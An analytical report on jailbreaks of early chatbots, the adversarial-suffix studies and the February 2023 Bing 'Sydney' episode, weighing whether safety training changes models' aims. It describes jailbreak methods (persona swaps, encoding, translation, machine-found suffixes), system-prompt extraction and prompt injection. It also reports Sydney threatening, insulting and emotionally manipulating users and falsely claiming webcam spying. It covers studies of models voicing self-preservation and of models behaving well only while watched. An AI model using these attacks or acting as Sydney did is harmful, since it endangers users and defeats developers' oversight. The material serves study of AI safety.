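# Jailbreaks and the Bing Sydney episode as evidence about controlling language models

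## How chatbots are trained and what the early jailbreaks showed

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model that a developer has trained further to hold a conversation, answer questions and refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its developer trained it not to do. People began posting jailbreaks for ChatGPT within a day of its release in November 2022. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-named Sydney internally, threatened some users and professed love to others.

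Researchers and commentators have since argued about what these episodes show. One reading is that this kind of training changes what a model says but not its aims. If so, a much more capable system could go wrong without provocation. Researchers call this misalignment, meaning that a model pursues or does something its developer did not intend, without a person steering it there. Another reading is that jailbreaks are misuse, meaning harm that a person intends and uses the model to cause, and that Sydney was a product Microsoft released carelessly. Each reading depends on a view of what training does to a model.

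### From base model to assistant

Chatbots begin as base models. A base model is a neural network that a developer has trained on a single task, predicting the next piece of text. Each piece, or token, is a word or a fragment of one. Given the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow:

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ)

To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and computes the probabilities again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, including the answer so far. An answer therefore tends to continue as it began, whether by refusing or agreeing, and attackers later exploited this heavily.

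The training text comes mostly from the internet. The computer scientist Kolter (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, put it at roughly ten trillion tokens but said he was guessing. Training on prediction requires only that the output resemble that text, not that the model help anybody. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, point to two consequences. Base models follow instructions poorly, probably because web pages contain few instructions with answers attached, and they reproduce the bias, abuse and profanity of their sources, sometimes in stronger form.

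Developers deal with both problems by fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples or feedback. In the post that introduced ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) said it started from a model in its GPT-3.5 series. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with the help of model-written suggestions. OpenAI then trained the model to imitate these conversations, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The examples can show a model what good answers and refusals look like, but only for the situations that someone wrote down. For other situations, the developer relies on generalisation. As Kolter explained, a model trained on a few examples of declining learns a broader habit of declining harmful requests. OpenAI also noted that imitation can mislead the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, while the example reflects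 what the trainer knows.

The next step was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI took a message the chatbot had written, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. It used many such rankings to build a reward model, a second network that scores answers by how much the trainers would probably like them. An optimisation algorithm then adjusted the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers. OpenAI repeated this process several times.

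RLHF can convey preferences that nobody could write out as rules, but it cannot specify anything beyond the raters' judgement. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, in practice the method aligns a model to whatever its raters reward or punish. OpenAI's list of limitations gives small examples of this. ChatGPT was long-winded partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked thorough, and it sometimes stated falsehoods with confidence, partly because this stage of training had no source of truth to check answers against. In this report, "safety training" means all the fine-tuning, of either kind, by which a developer tries to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably.

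The last layer, the system prompt, involves no training. It is a block of instructions that the developer places before the user's text, for example to assign the assistant a role or tell it to avoid harm. Developers can write and change it quickly. But the model receives the system prompt, the conversation and the user's message as one sequence of tokens, with markers to show who wrote which part. The developer's instructions and the user's text both make some continuations more likely and others less likely. How far the developer's instructions outweigh the user's text depends on what the model learned in training.

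Developers also filter the model's inputs and outputs. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early study of why safety training fails, distinguishes this filtering from training itself. OpenAI ran such a filter on ChatGPT from the start and expected it to miss some bad content and flag some harmless content. *Jailbroken* also mentions red teaming, in which testers look for weaknesses so that the developer can train against them.

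### Who controls the model, and the jailbreaks of 2022

All of this serves developer control, meaning that the maker of the model decides what it will and will not do. Under user control, the person typing decides. For most requests the distinction doesn't matter, since the developer wants the model to do as the user asks. A jailbreak matters when their wishes conflict, because it takes control from the developer and gives it to the user. Sometimes neither of them is in control. Carlini and colleagues describe an assistant that reads its user's email, which a stranger can hijack through the text of a message. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

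OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free research preview. According to a press account that the programmer Willison (2023) quoted, OpenAI staff had bet on how many people would try it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Few internal tests could have covered the range of prompts that so many people would type.

Users got past the refusals almost at once, without any technical skill. Some asked for forbidden material inside a story or a play. Carlini and colleagues recount that others told the chatbot they were researchers who needed examples of what a language model should not say. The best-known kind of jailbreak changed the persona, the character that a model's text expresses. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* describes users who got slurs and conspiracy theories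 from ChatGPT by telling it that it was a different AI, free of OpenAI's rules. Because the same persona worked for several kinds of forbidden content, it was already a rough universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many different forbidden requests.

Much of the early jailbreaking was done for fun. Early in 2023, Alex Albert set up a website where visitors could submit jailbreaks and vote on them. He told Fortune (2023) that getting a forbidden answer was like unlocking the next level of a video game. His newsletter about jailbreaks soon had several thousand followers.

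OpenAI conceded in its launch post that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions", and invited users to report bad outputs. The jailbreaks then showed how little effort it took to get such responses. OpenAI updated the model several times over the following months. A report that Willison (2023) quoted that March describes the method as adversarial training, in which one chatbot attacks another and the developer adds the successful attacks to the training data in the hope that the target learns to ignore them. Individual jailbreaks stopped working, but users found new ones.

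The early jailbreaks provided only anecdotal evidence. Nobody knew how often a given trick worked, or whether a patched model had become harder to break or had merely learned to recognise the wording of earlier jailbreaks. In 2023 two groups of researchers, with some members in common, tried to study the problem more systematically.

### Does an aligned model stay aligned under attack?

Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, had studied adversarial robustness before they turned to chatbots. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a system keeps its intended behaviour when someone searches for inputs that break it. Since about 2013, researchers had known that small, carefully computed changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it, often in whatever way the attacker chose. The group wanted to know whether safety training gave language models any adversarial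 robustness.

Researchers study such inputs because real attackers may use them and, more importantly to the group, because they reveal the worst case. An engineer might likewise test a self-driving car against the most hostile road conditions imaginable without believing that anyone will arrange them. The paper also considers existential risk, though only in one conditional sentence. Some alignment researchers think that humanity will survive only if sufficiently advanced models are aligned. If they are right, the group wrote, an attack that made such a model misaligned "even once would be devastating". The paper takes no position on whether they are right. A chatbot that refuses 99.9% of harmful requests is a fairly safe consumer product, but if humanity's survival depended on those refusals, the important figure would be the 0.1% of requests it doesn't refuse.

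The first experiments seemed reassuring. The group used two existing methods for computing adversarial text, which could alter up to thirty tokens, to try to make models emit toxic phrases. The better method succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-2, an older model with no chat or safety training. It succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, an open chatbot whose makers had fine-tuned it to avoid such output.

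The researchers then tested the attacks on a set of GPT-2 puzzles for which they had already found a working input by brute force. The better method solved 11.1% of them, or 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. An attack that misses most of the solutions known to exist cannot show that a model has none, so the low success rate against Vicuna was little evidence that Vicuna could resist attacks.

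Several open models accepted images as well as text. An image is much easier to optimise than a sentence, because pixel values vary almost continuously and words do not. Using optimised images, researchers made all three models they tested produce specific toxic phrases in 100% of trials. One version of these models had been trained with RLHF, and it was no more resistant than the others.

The group used a crude measure of success. A trial counted if the chosen phrase appeared anywhere in the output, even in the few text experiments where Vicuna swore and then took it back. The group also called the harms it demonstrated fairly benign. It explicitly conjectured that a better method for attacking text would probably make safety-trained models misbehave too.

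### Suffixes that worked on models nobody had attacked

Within weeks, Zou, Wang and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, published a better method. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), they automated the search for adversarial suffixes. An adversarial suffix is a machine-found string, often meaningless to people, that acts as a jailbreak when added to the end of an otherwise unchanged request.

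A program searched for a suffix that made the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The team did not need to specify the harmful content, since a model that has begun by agreeing usually goes on to supply it. The search required access to a model's internals, so the team ran it on open models, using 25 forbidden requests at once. The resulting suffixes were universal jailbreaks. On 100 further requests not used in the search, a single suffix succeeded 98% of the time with Vicuna and 84% of the time with Meta's Llama 2 chatbot.

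The surprise came when the team gave suffixes from the open models to commercial chatbots whose internals it had never seen. It tried 388 forbidden requests on each. The results table of Zou and colleagues has these success rates:

| Model | Request alone | Best single short suffix | At least one suffix works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
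| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The most widely circulated success rates were 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. These come from the paper's running text and differ from those in its table, though the figures for PaLM 2 and Claude 2 match. All the headline rates correspond to the table's last column, where the team counted a request as broken if any of four suffixes worked, the fourth being the other three joined together. This is a fair measure of the danger from a patient attacker, but it overstates how well any single suffix works.

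The team counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt at the forbidden task, sometimes relying on human judgement. They did not check whether the instructions would have worked. For PaLM 2, they took eight answers to each request and counted a success if any of them complied, whereas they ran the OpenAI and Anthropic models on settings meant to produce the same answer every time. PaLM 2's 66% success rate is therefore not quite comparable with the others.

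I would read the 2.1% success rate against Claude 2 as a measure of how well these particular suffixes transferred, not of how Claude 2 would have fared against an attack built for it. The team acknowledged that newer models seemed harder to break, which could mean that better safety training was already solving the problem, but it also gave reasons for doubt. Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so an attack on Vicuna would naturally transfer better to OpenAI's models than to Anthropic's. A content filter in Claude's chat interface may have stopped some requests before they reached the model. The team also got Claude 2 to comply in at least one case by manually putting a simple word game before the request.

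Hand-editing also helped elsewhere. One member of the team spent up to thirty seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of the reworded requests succeeded.

It remained unclear why the suffixes transferred. Kolter, a senior researcher on the paper, hypothesized that the most likely cause was that all these models learn from much the same internet text and pick up the same odd regularities, some of them meaningless to people.

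### What the researchers concluded

Zou and colleagues used "alignment" narrowly, to mean training a model not to generate harmful content. They wrote in a footnote that they expected their results to apply to other alignment objectives. They did not test this, and much of the later dispute is about whether it is true.

Zou and colleagues were pessimistic mainly because of the record in computer vision. A decade of work had produced defences for image classifiers that were slow, reduced accuracy and stopped only narrow kinds of attack, and hardly anyone used them. On their paper's website, they wrote that it was unclear whether developers could ever fully patch the flaw, and that the nature of deep learning might make it inevitable. The security specialist Schneier went further in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, writing that he did not expect language models ever to be fully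 secure against such attacks. In the paper itself, Zou and colleagues left open whether adversarial training would work, whether a model could become robust and stay capable, and whether more of the usual safety training would partly solve the problem.

The researchers told the companies about their method before publishing it in full. They reasoned that manual jailbreaks were already widespread and that publication would add little harm for the time being.

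In a talk in December 2023, Kolter made ChatGPT produce a tutorial on starting a car without its key, then asked whether anyone should care. He said he had no idea whether the instructions were right, and anyone could find the same thing online. He granted that for chatbots of that time, it was "just not that big a deal". But he thought fine-tuning had hidden the dangerous knowledge rather than erased it, and that in vastly more capable models the ability to get round alignment might be a serious problem in itself.

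Kolter was concerned because companies were starting to build language models into larger systems that read web pages, emails and other text from strangers, where an attack could turn the system against its user. Safety filters were vulnerable too. Meta had released a language model for judging whether content was safe, and later the same day Kolter's group found a string that made it classify a request for bomb-making instructions as safe. He advised developers to use language models where they had proper mitigations or where a failure would do little harm, and said that he used ChatGPT all the time himself.

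## What Bing Chat did in February 2023 and how it had been trained

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft announced a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot built on technology from OpenAI. It opened the chatbot to a limited group of testers and put everyone else on a waiting list. Unlike ChatGPT at the time, Bing Chat could search the web during a conversation. *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's description of its safety work, explains that each time a user wrote, the model received the new message, the recent conversation, the top search results and the system prompt. Text that strangers had published online could therefore end up in the model's input alongside Microsoft's instructions.

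People first noticed factual errors. In the launch demonstration, Bing Chat summarized the clothing company Gap's accounts and invented many of the figures (Willison, 2023, *Bing*). Then testers began posting conversations in which the chatbot insulted and threatened them. How much they had provoked it varied from case to case.

### The leaked instructions and the threat to Marvin von Hagen

Within two days of the launch, Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got the chatbot to print its system prompt, and Willison (2023) posted extracts on February 9. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, obtained much the same text by posing as an OpenAI developer. The prompt gave the chatbot the code name Sydney, which it was not to disclose. Its answers were to be positive, entertaining and engaging, and it was to refuse requests for its rules because these were "confidential and permanent".

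A language model can invent a plausible set of rules when someone asks for one, so the leak needed checking. Several people got effectively the same document by different methods, and Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that Liu's version was genuine. It may not have been complete, because Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for Bing, wrote on Twitter that the real prompt would also contain sample exchanges.

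Both students had attacked the chatbot deliberately and got only a document listing its rules. The threat came several days later, after von Hagen had tweeted the rules. He asked Bing what it knew about him, what it thought of him, and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. Bing searched the web, found his tweets, and called him a potential threat. It said its rules mattered more than not harming him and warned that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again. It also said it would not harm him unless he harmed it first.

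Von Hagen's question was provocative because it asked Bing to choose between its rules and his safety, but he did not ask the chatbot to play a villain or ignore its instructions. The reply opens with the greeting that the leaked rules reserved for the start of a conversation, so this was probably Bing's first message to him. Much of the reply can be traced to the model's input. The search results described a hacker, the system prompt described rules that nobody was allowed to change, and some of the later sentences closely paraphrase those rules.

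### A quarrel about the date

In the best-known case that began with an innocent question, a Reddit user asked Bing on February 12 where *Avatar* was showing, and explained that they meant the sequel. Bing replied that the film was not due out until December 2022. When the user asked for the date, Bing correctly gave February 12, 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, Bing changed the year to 2022, insisted on it, and suggested that the user's phone might have a virus.

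The user told Bing that it was wrong and asked why it sounded aggressive, but stayed civil and offered to explain. Bing answered that the user had been "wrong, confused, and rude" and had not been a good user. It ended by giving the user three options: apologise, stop arguing, or start again with a better attitude. The interface showed buttons for the first two. Willison wondered whether the screenshots were a prank but thought they were real, because they resembled other testers' reports and the user's posting history looked ordinary.

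The user had only contradicted the chatbot. Parakhin later attributed quarrels like this to the model mixing up who had said what over many turns and continuing the pattern. If two parties have been arguing, the most likely next text is more argument. Next-token prediction therefore explains the escalation fairly well, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT, which also predicts the next token, so rarely did the same.

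Other cases fall somewhere between an attack and an ordinary question. Fortune reported on February 14 that some testers were trying to extract secrets while others only wanted film times or the date. One person pointed out that Bing could not remember earlier conversations and asked how that felt. Bing replied with a long lament that ended by asking why it had to be Bing Search. Another person removed a mention of the chatbot from a text and asked Bing to translate the edited version. Bing found the original online, refused, and said the user was hurting its feelings.

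A reporter from the Associated Press asked Bing to explain its complaints about news coverage of its mistakes. *AI #1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's roundup of the episode, includes an extract in which Bing compared the reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence that the reporter was involved in a murder in the 1990s. The interview was long and persistent, but it is ordinary for a journalist to ask about errors.

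A reporter at The Verge did more to prompt the answer he got. He asked Bing for inside gossip about Microsoft, and Bing told him it had watched its developers through their webcams, according to *Bing Unbound*, another roundup. Bing could search and write text but had no access to anyone's webcam. Mowshowitz thought the user had clearly primed Bing's claim.

### Kevin Roose's two hours

On the evening of February 14, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked to Bing for two hours. His column about the conversation made Sydney famous, and The Irish Times (2023) republished it as *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it. Here's why*.

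Roose first asked for the chatbot's code name and instructions, and Bing declined. He then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of a person that holds hidden and dark desires, and pressed Bing to describe its own. Bing wrote that if it had a shadow self, that self would be tired of its rules and want to be free, powerful and alive. When Roose asked what it would do if it gave in to such desires, it listed hacking and spreading misinformation. It later wrote a message about deadly viruses and nuclear codes, which a safety filter then deleted. About an hour in, Bing said that its name was Sydney and that it loved Roose. It spent much of the second hour telling him that he did not love his wife.

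Roose acknowledged that he had pushed the chatbot "out of its comfort zone" to test its limits. Mowshowitz went through the published transcript step by step and described the session as a reporter manipulating a source. When the filter removed an answer, Roose asked for it again as a hypothetical and got it. When Bing called him pushy and manipulative and asked to end the conversation, he went back to friendly questions until it was answering freely again. He then confirmed that he was its friend and asked for a secret it had never told anyone, and Bing responded by declaring its love for him.

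As Mowshowitz describes the transcript, Bing's declaration of love followed an hour of talk about hidden desires and then a request for a secret between friends. That made it a fairly predictable continuation, which doesn't support Roose's claim in the column that it came "out of nowhere". The talk of viruses and propaganda is even weaker evidence of unprompted behavior, because Bing was answering Roose's question about what the darkest version of itself would want.

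Bing's later behaviour is harder to attribute to Roose. He told Bing that he was happily married and tried to change the subject. When he asked for help buying a rake, Bing gave sensible advice with links, then went back to asking for his love. Roose had certainly led the model into this persona, but he could not get it out by asking, and for much of that second hour it behaved in a way that neither he nor Microsoft wanted.

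### Microsoft's explanation and its limits on conversation

Microsoft responded on February 15 with *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing. It reported that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up, but conceded that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into a tone Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft said this happened because long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. It added that the unintended tone took a lot of prompting to produce and that most people would never see it.

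Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he did not know why Bing had declared its love. He thought the length and range of the conversation might have contributed, and said that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". On February 17 Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and fifty exchanges per day (OnMSFT, *Major quality improvement coming to the new Bing this week*, 2023). It also made the chatbot end the conversation when someone asked about its feelings. Microsoft later relaxed the limits in stages, eventually allowing thirty exchanges per conversation.

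The explanation fits Roose's session and probably the Associated Press interview, but it fits the other cases less well. In the extracts Willison published, the quarrel about *Avatar* turned hostile well before the fifteenth message. The threat to von Hagen seems to have come in the first reply. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Associated Press that it was disingenuous to treat the failures as a matter of tone, given that OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT's toxic output.

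Scott's remark about the lab is also hard to reconcile with what testers had already told Microsoft. Willison (2024) recalls in *Notes from Bing Chat* that on November 23, 2022, a week before the release of ChatGPT, a user in India complained on a Microsoft forum that a chatbot called Sydney was misbehaving. The user had compared Sydney unfavourably with another AI. When the user threatened to report Sydney, it replied that nobody would listen and that the user was "irrelevant and doomed", according to the exchange that Fortune reprinted. Semafor found a second tester who wanted the chatbot repaired or removed, and a customer service representative who did not understand what the complaint was about. Parakhin, however, had tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with no negative feedback of this type.

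The November replies may have come from a different model, since Parakhin described a gradual change from Microsoft's own model to OpenAI's best one. But the complaints show that somebody could have found this sort of hostility before launch. Microsoft had run many rounds of testing, and the new measures it described were for jailbreaks, harmful content and statements that the search results didn't support. Parakhin said that his team had concentrated on accuracy, security and the usual list of harms. Most users sent one to three messages, so a chatbot that became hostile in the tenth was easy to miss.

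### Branwen's hypothesis: no RLHF

ChatGPT had been public for more than two months and had produced nothing comparable. Willison suspected that Microsoft had skipped RLHF and relied on the system prompt instead. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, developed this idea further, and Willison (2023) linked to his version on February 19.

Branwen proposed that Sydney was an early GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. On his account, OpenAI had not shared the ratings and code behind ChatGPT's RLHF, and Microsoft had too little time to build its own version because it wanted to launch before Google and had only about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Its engineers would have used supervised fine-tuning on sample dialogues because it was quick and reliable, perhaps with data from the company's older chatbots. They then connected the model to live web search.

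The hypothesis explains much of what testers saw. A model trained only to imitate good conversations gets no training in recovering from bad ones. When a conversation strays from the examples, the model writes something slightly odd, which becomes part of the input for its next message. The errors build up until the chatbot declares its love or demands an apology. RLHF trains the model on answers it has written itself, so it can teach the model to return to its usual manner, as ChatGPT tended to do and Sydney did not. Sydney also repeated sentence patterns at length, a habit of base models that human raters dislike and that RLHF would probably have removed.

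Web search was a further problem because, once people had written about Sydney's threats, a question about Sydney could add those reports to the model's input. There, they described the character the model was supposed to be. Von Hagen's case is a simple example of this loop.

Branwen and others found several kinds of evidence:

- **Sarah Bird's account.** Bird, who led responsible-AI engineering for the model at Microsoft, described the preparation in the launch presentation. She mentioned fine-tuning in partnership with OpenAI. She also described a simulator in which the model played a hostile user in thousands of conversations with Bing, and the automatic labelling of the results. She did not mention RLHF.
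- **Parakhin's posts.** On March 1, 2023, explaining a new choice of chat styles, he wrote that the changes included "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Branwen took this to mean that earlier versions might have had fine-tuning alone.
- **OpenAI's warning.** The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training, as Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* recounts. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, OpenAI had said that it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses.
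- **The identity of the model.** When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on it.

The confirmation that Sydney was GPT-4 settles only the least important part of the hypothesis. Branwen treated it as confirming the rest as well, but a GPT-4 model could have been trained with or without RLHF. Bird's silence about RLHF is suggestive, though she was addressing the public at a product launch, and engineers commonly use "fine-tuning" as a term that includes RLHF. Parakhin's sentence can also be read as describing new versions of something Microsoft already did. *Bing Chat AI Models May Be Updated Three Times Per Year* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2023) reported that he was mentioning "small RLHF tuning runs" by May. This shows that Microsoft used the method by then, but not whether it had done so in February.

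Microsoft's timeline also weakens the deadline argument. The company dates its first tests of GPT-4 to late summer 2022, so its engineers had known the model for about six months, not ten weeks. Branwen acknowledged that the work might have taken six months, but thought that was still too short to reproduce what had taken OpenAI years.

The Journal's report is probably the strongest evidence, because it describes a warning given before the failures occurred. But it supports only the claim that OpenAI thought the model needed more training, which is more modest than Branwen's claim. Nobody has published a record of what training the model had already received, and a short or badly executed round of RLHF would fit the warning about as well as no RLHF at all.

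### Hubinger's hypothesis: a larger model

In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger collected screenshots of the hostile conversations and wrote that he was surprised at how bad the fine-tuning seemed to be. He did not know the cause, but he offered a hypothesis he called scary, that Bing used a larger model than ChatGPT and that such failures are harder to remove from larger models. In the comments, he agreed that many other explanations were plausible.

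As evidence, Hubinger cited *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic that he had worked on. The researchers used language models to write large sets of test questions about traits such as a desire to avoid being shut down. They measured how often models of different sizes, with different amounts of RLHF, chose the answer that expressed each trait. Larger models more often chose answers that expressed a desire to gain resources or preserve their goals. More RLHF did not reliably remove such answers, and for some traits it made them more common.

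One reader objected that the study had tested only models writing as an assistant character. Its results therefore describe what that character tends to say when a larger model writes it, and a different prompt or fine-tuning might avoid the problem. The objection is fair if the question is what the study shows about large models in general. It applies less to Sydney, as Branwen replied, because Sydney was an assistant character and companies were going to keep building such characters.

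The small size of the effect is a bigger difficulty. On Branwen's reading of the graphs, the two largest models chose the self-preserving answer about 60% of the time before any RLHF, while the smaller ones stayed near the 50% expected by chance. That is a real difference in answers to test questions, but it is far from threatening users. Mowshowitz also pointed out that expressing a desire for resources is very different from pursuing them. The study also found that large models tend to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, but Sydney spent a whole conversation refusing to agree that it was 2023.

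OpenAI released GPT-4 in its own chatbot in March 2023, after RLHF. The model had plenty of faults, and people jailbroke it, but it did not become known for threatening its users. If size were the main cause of Bing Chat's behaviour, one would expect similar trouble from OpenAI's chatbot. The comparison is imperfect, since Microsoft had an earlier version of the model and had attached a search engine to it, but it still favours Branwen's explanation over Hubinger's.

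### What the cause changes

If Microsoft skipped RLHF, the Sydney episode doesn't test RLHF. In that case, it shows how a capable model behaves with supervised fine-tuning and a page-long system prompt. The model is a passable assistant for ordinary searches, but a few contradictions or a search result about itself can be enough to bring out another persona. The episode is also a lesson about Microsoft's decision to release the chatbot despite OpenAI's warning and complaints already on its own forum.

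The published evidence suggests that Microsoft did not apply RLHF to Sydney as thoroughly as OpenAI did to ChatGPT. The evidence fits Sydney having had less training than ChatGPT better than it fits Sydney having had no RLHF at all, but in either case we can learn little from Sydney about how well the full method works. The episode would be much stronger evidence if Sydney had been trained as thoroughly as ChatGPT and had still become hostile to its users. The main method for making chatbots behave would then have failed on the most capable model available, without anyone having to attack it, and Hubinger's hypothesis would give a reason to expect worse from the next one.

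None of this shows that RLHF is free of problems. Branwen himself thought the jailbreaks of ChatGPT, which was certainly trained with RLHF, had already exposed them. Those jailbreaks are better evidence than anything Sydney wrote for the argument that safety training leaves a model's aims untouched.

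## The pessimists' case that safety training is shallow

Some observers already believed that a developer can train a model to behave well without giving it good aims, and they took the jailbreaks and Sydney as confirmation. Their case contains three arguments that people often conflate. The first concerns competence, since OpenAI tried hard to prevent certain outputs and failed. The second is that safety training may produce a collection of narrow habits instead of the rule the developer intended. The third concerns whether companies would slow down if something went wrong. The three arguments rest on different evidence, so an objection to one often doesn't affect the others.

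### OpenAI tried and could not

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, that OpenAI could not reliably control what its chatbot said. He set aside whether it matters if a chatbot says something racist. OpenAI thought it mattered and worked hard to prevent it with the best method available, but users got racist answers anyway. The people he had talked to in the field admitted that they had no better method ready for when AI systems would be much smarter and run vital infrastructure.

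Alexander had seen this problem on a smaller scale when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to train a story-writing model to avoid violent scenes, however suggestive the prompt. The training made the model less likely to write violence, but skilled prompters could still get it to. Redwood had to find and penalise about six thousand bad responses to halve the failure rate, and Alexander guessed that another six thousand might halve it again. If every further batch did the same, ten batches, or sixty thousand examples, would cut the failure rate to about a thousandth of its original level, but no number of batches would bring it to zero.

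Alexander was also struck by how strange the failures were. ChatGPT gave forbidden answers when users wrote in a cutesy internet dialect, encoded the request, or put something resembling a line of computer code in front of it. A person who had learned not to help car thieves would not start helping because the request was encoded. This suggested to Alexander that training had made an alien system seem roughly human on the surface.

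The failures were also relevant to an old reassurance about AI, that any system clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to know what its makers wanted. ChatGPT could explain its rules and why they were good, and then break them. One user asked it to play Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for two decades. It explained in his voice why its behaviour was wrong, then continued. Alexander admitted that people also do things they can explain are bad, such as eating bagels instead of vegetables. He had also heard rumours that more capable models did a little better.

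Yudkowsky was more interested in OpenAI's testing. He guessed that the company thought it was taking serious precautions but had nobody who was really good at breaking things, so people online broke its chatbot within a day. He based this partly on ChatGPT often denying abilities that users then found it had. He assumed OpenAI's trainers had believed those denials were mostly true.

This was a guess about what OpenAI knew, and the company's launch post had warned of such failures. Yudkowsky thought such vague predictions would fit almost any outcome. He suggested that a company in OpenAI's position publish hashes of the attacks it already knew about. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but it lets the company prove later that it had the text when it published the hash. OpenAI published nothing like that, so outsiders could not tell how much the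 company had foreseen.

The competence argument holds even if OpenAI wasn't surprised, because a company that knew about the attacks and released the chatbot anyway still had no way to prevent them. Yudkowsky offered a hypothesis about why prevention is hard. To predict internet text, a network has to build general abilities that draw on many of its parts. When a developer then trains it not to use one of them, the training algorithm can find a small local patch more easily than it can remove the ability. Another comment in the discussion added that a request for a poem about hotwiring a car may not pass through the patched part of the network. Yudkowsky said there was no way to know whether he was right, because nobody could see inside these networks in enough detail.

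Sydney is weaker evidence here, because Microsoft may not have trained it very thoroughly. Mowshowitz partly got around this by looking at racist output, which Microsoft clearly wanted to prevent because it reliably leads to damaging news stories. He considered this the fairest test of whether the company could stop what it wanted to stop, and testers got racist output from Sydney as well.

Alexander did not expect any of this to hurt OpenAI for long. He thought the company would train away the failures that users found and might reach the usual standard of computer security, where an intelligence agency and a few obsessives can break a product but everyone else uses it as intended. He thought that would probably be good enough for the next few models, but not for an AI whose failure even once would be a disaster, or for one that behaves well only while someone is watching. RLHF rewards and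 penalises the behaviour that trainers see, so a system smart enough to understand its situation could behave well until training was over. Alexander said that ChatGPT was too dumb to do this.

The jailbreaks bear directly on the first of those worries, since they show that OpenAI had not come close to eliminating failures. They have little bearing on the second, because a model that gives a stranger a methamphetamine recipe on its first day in public is not hiding anything from its developer.

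### What the model learned instead of the rule

The competence argument could hold even if the technology were merely immature. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a 2026 forum essay, makes the stronger claim that jailbreaks are evidence of inner misalignment, which means that a model has learned an aim or rule other than the one its training signal rewarded. The essay replies to "alignment by default", the view that capable models will pick up human values fairly easily because the text they learn from is full of them. It names Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Jan Leike among those who have expressed this kind of optimism.

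The argument has five steps:

1. **The rule is simple.** Models should not help people do things that will foreseeably cause serious harm. The essay considers only flagrant requests, such as a recipe for a nerve agent or help with hacking a hospital.
2. **The training data contain it in abundance.** Anything that has read the internet should be able to guess that people disapprove of helping with such things.
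3. **Developers have trained it heavily.** No rater ever marked a nerve agent recipe as a good answer, so the training signal pointed the right way. Companies have also had years to work on the problem and strong commercial reasons to solve it.
4. **The model recognises the harm**, apparently even while someone is jailbreaking it.
5. **The model complies anyway** when the request arrives in an unfamiliar form.

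The essay concludes that safety training taught the models narrow substitutes for the rule, which lead them to refuse requests like those in training but fail on others. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The author argues that if alignment by default worked anywhere, it should have worked here.

For the fifth step, the essay lists tricks that have worked over the years. People have translated requests into less common languages, put them in the past tense, encoded them, embedded them in data files, filled the prompt with examples of an assistant complying, and escalated gradually over a long conversation. Developers patch one trick and users find another, often within days of a new model's release. Anybody who understood the rule would recognise all of these as attempts to get around it. The author already believed in inner misalignment but was still surprised by how badly the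 models generalised.

The rule looks simple partly because the essay considers only flagrant cases. A developer has to train one model for every request, including those from novelists, chemistry students and people who guard chemical stores, so it can't just teach the model to avoid a topic. Raters never rewarded a nerve agent recipe, but they did reward following instructions, and developers also want the model to translate, stay in character and complete files in the right format. Alexander had noticed that such goals conflict in ordinary use, where ChatGPT would invent an answer when it couldn't both sound helpful and tell the truth. Some jailbreaks probably exploit the same kind of conflict by making refusal look like a failure to do something else that training rewarded. If so, the training signal as a whole was less clear than the essay assumes, although the developer still didn't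 get the behaviour it wanted.

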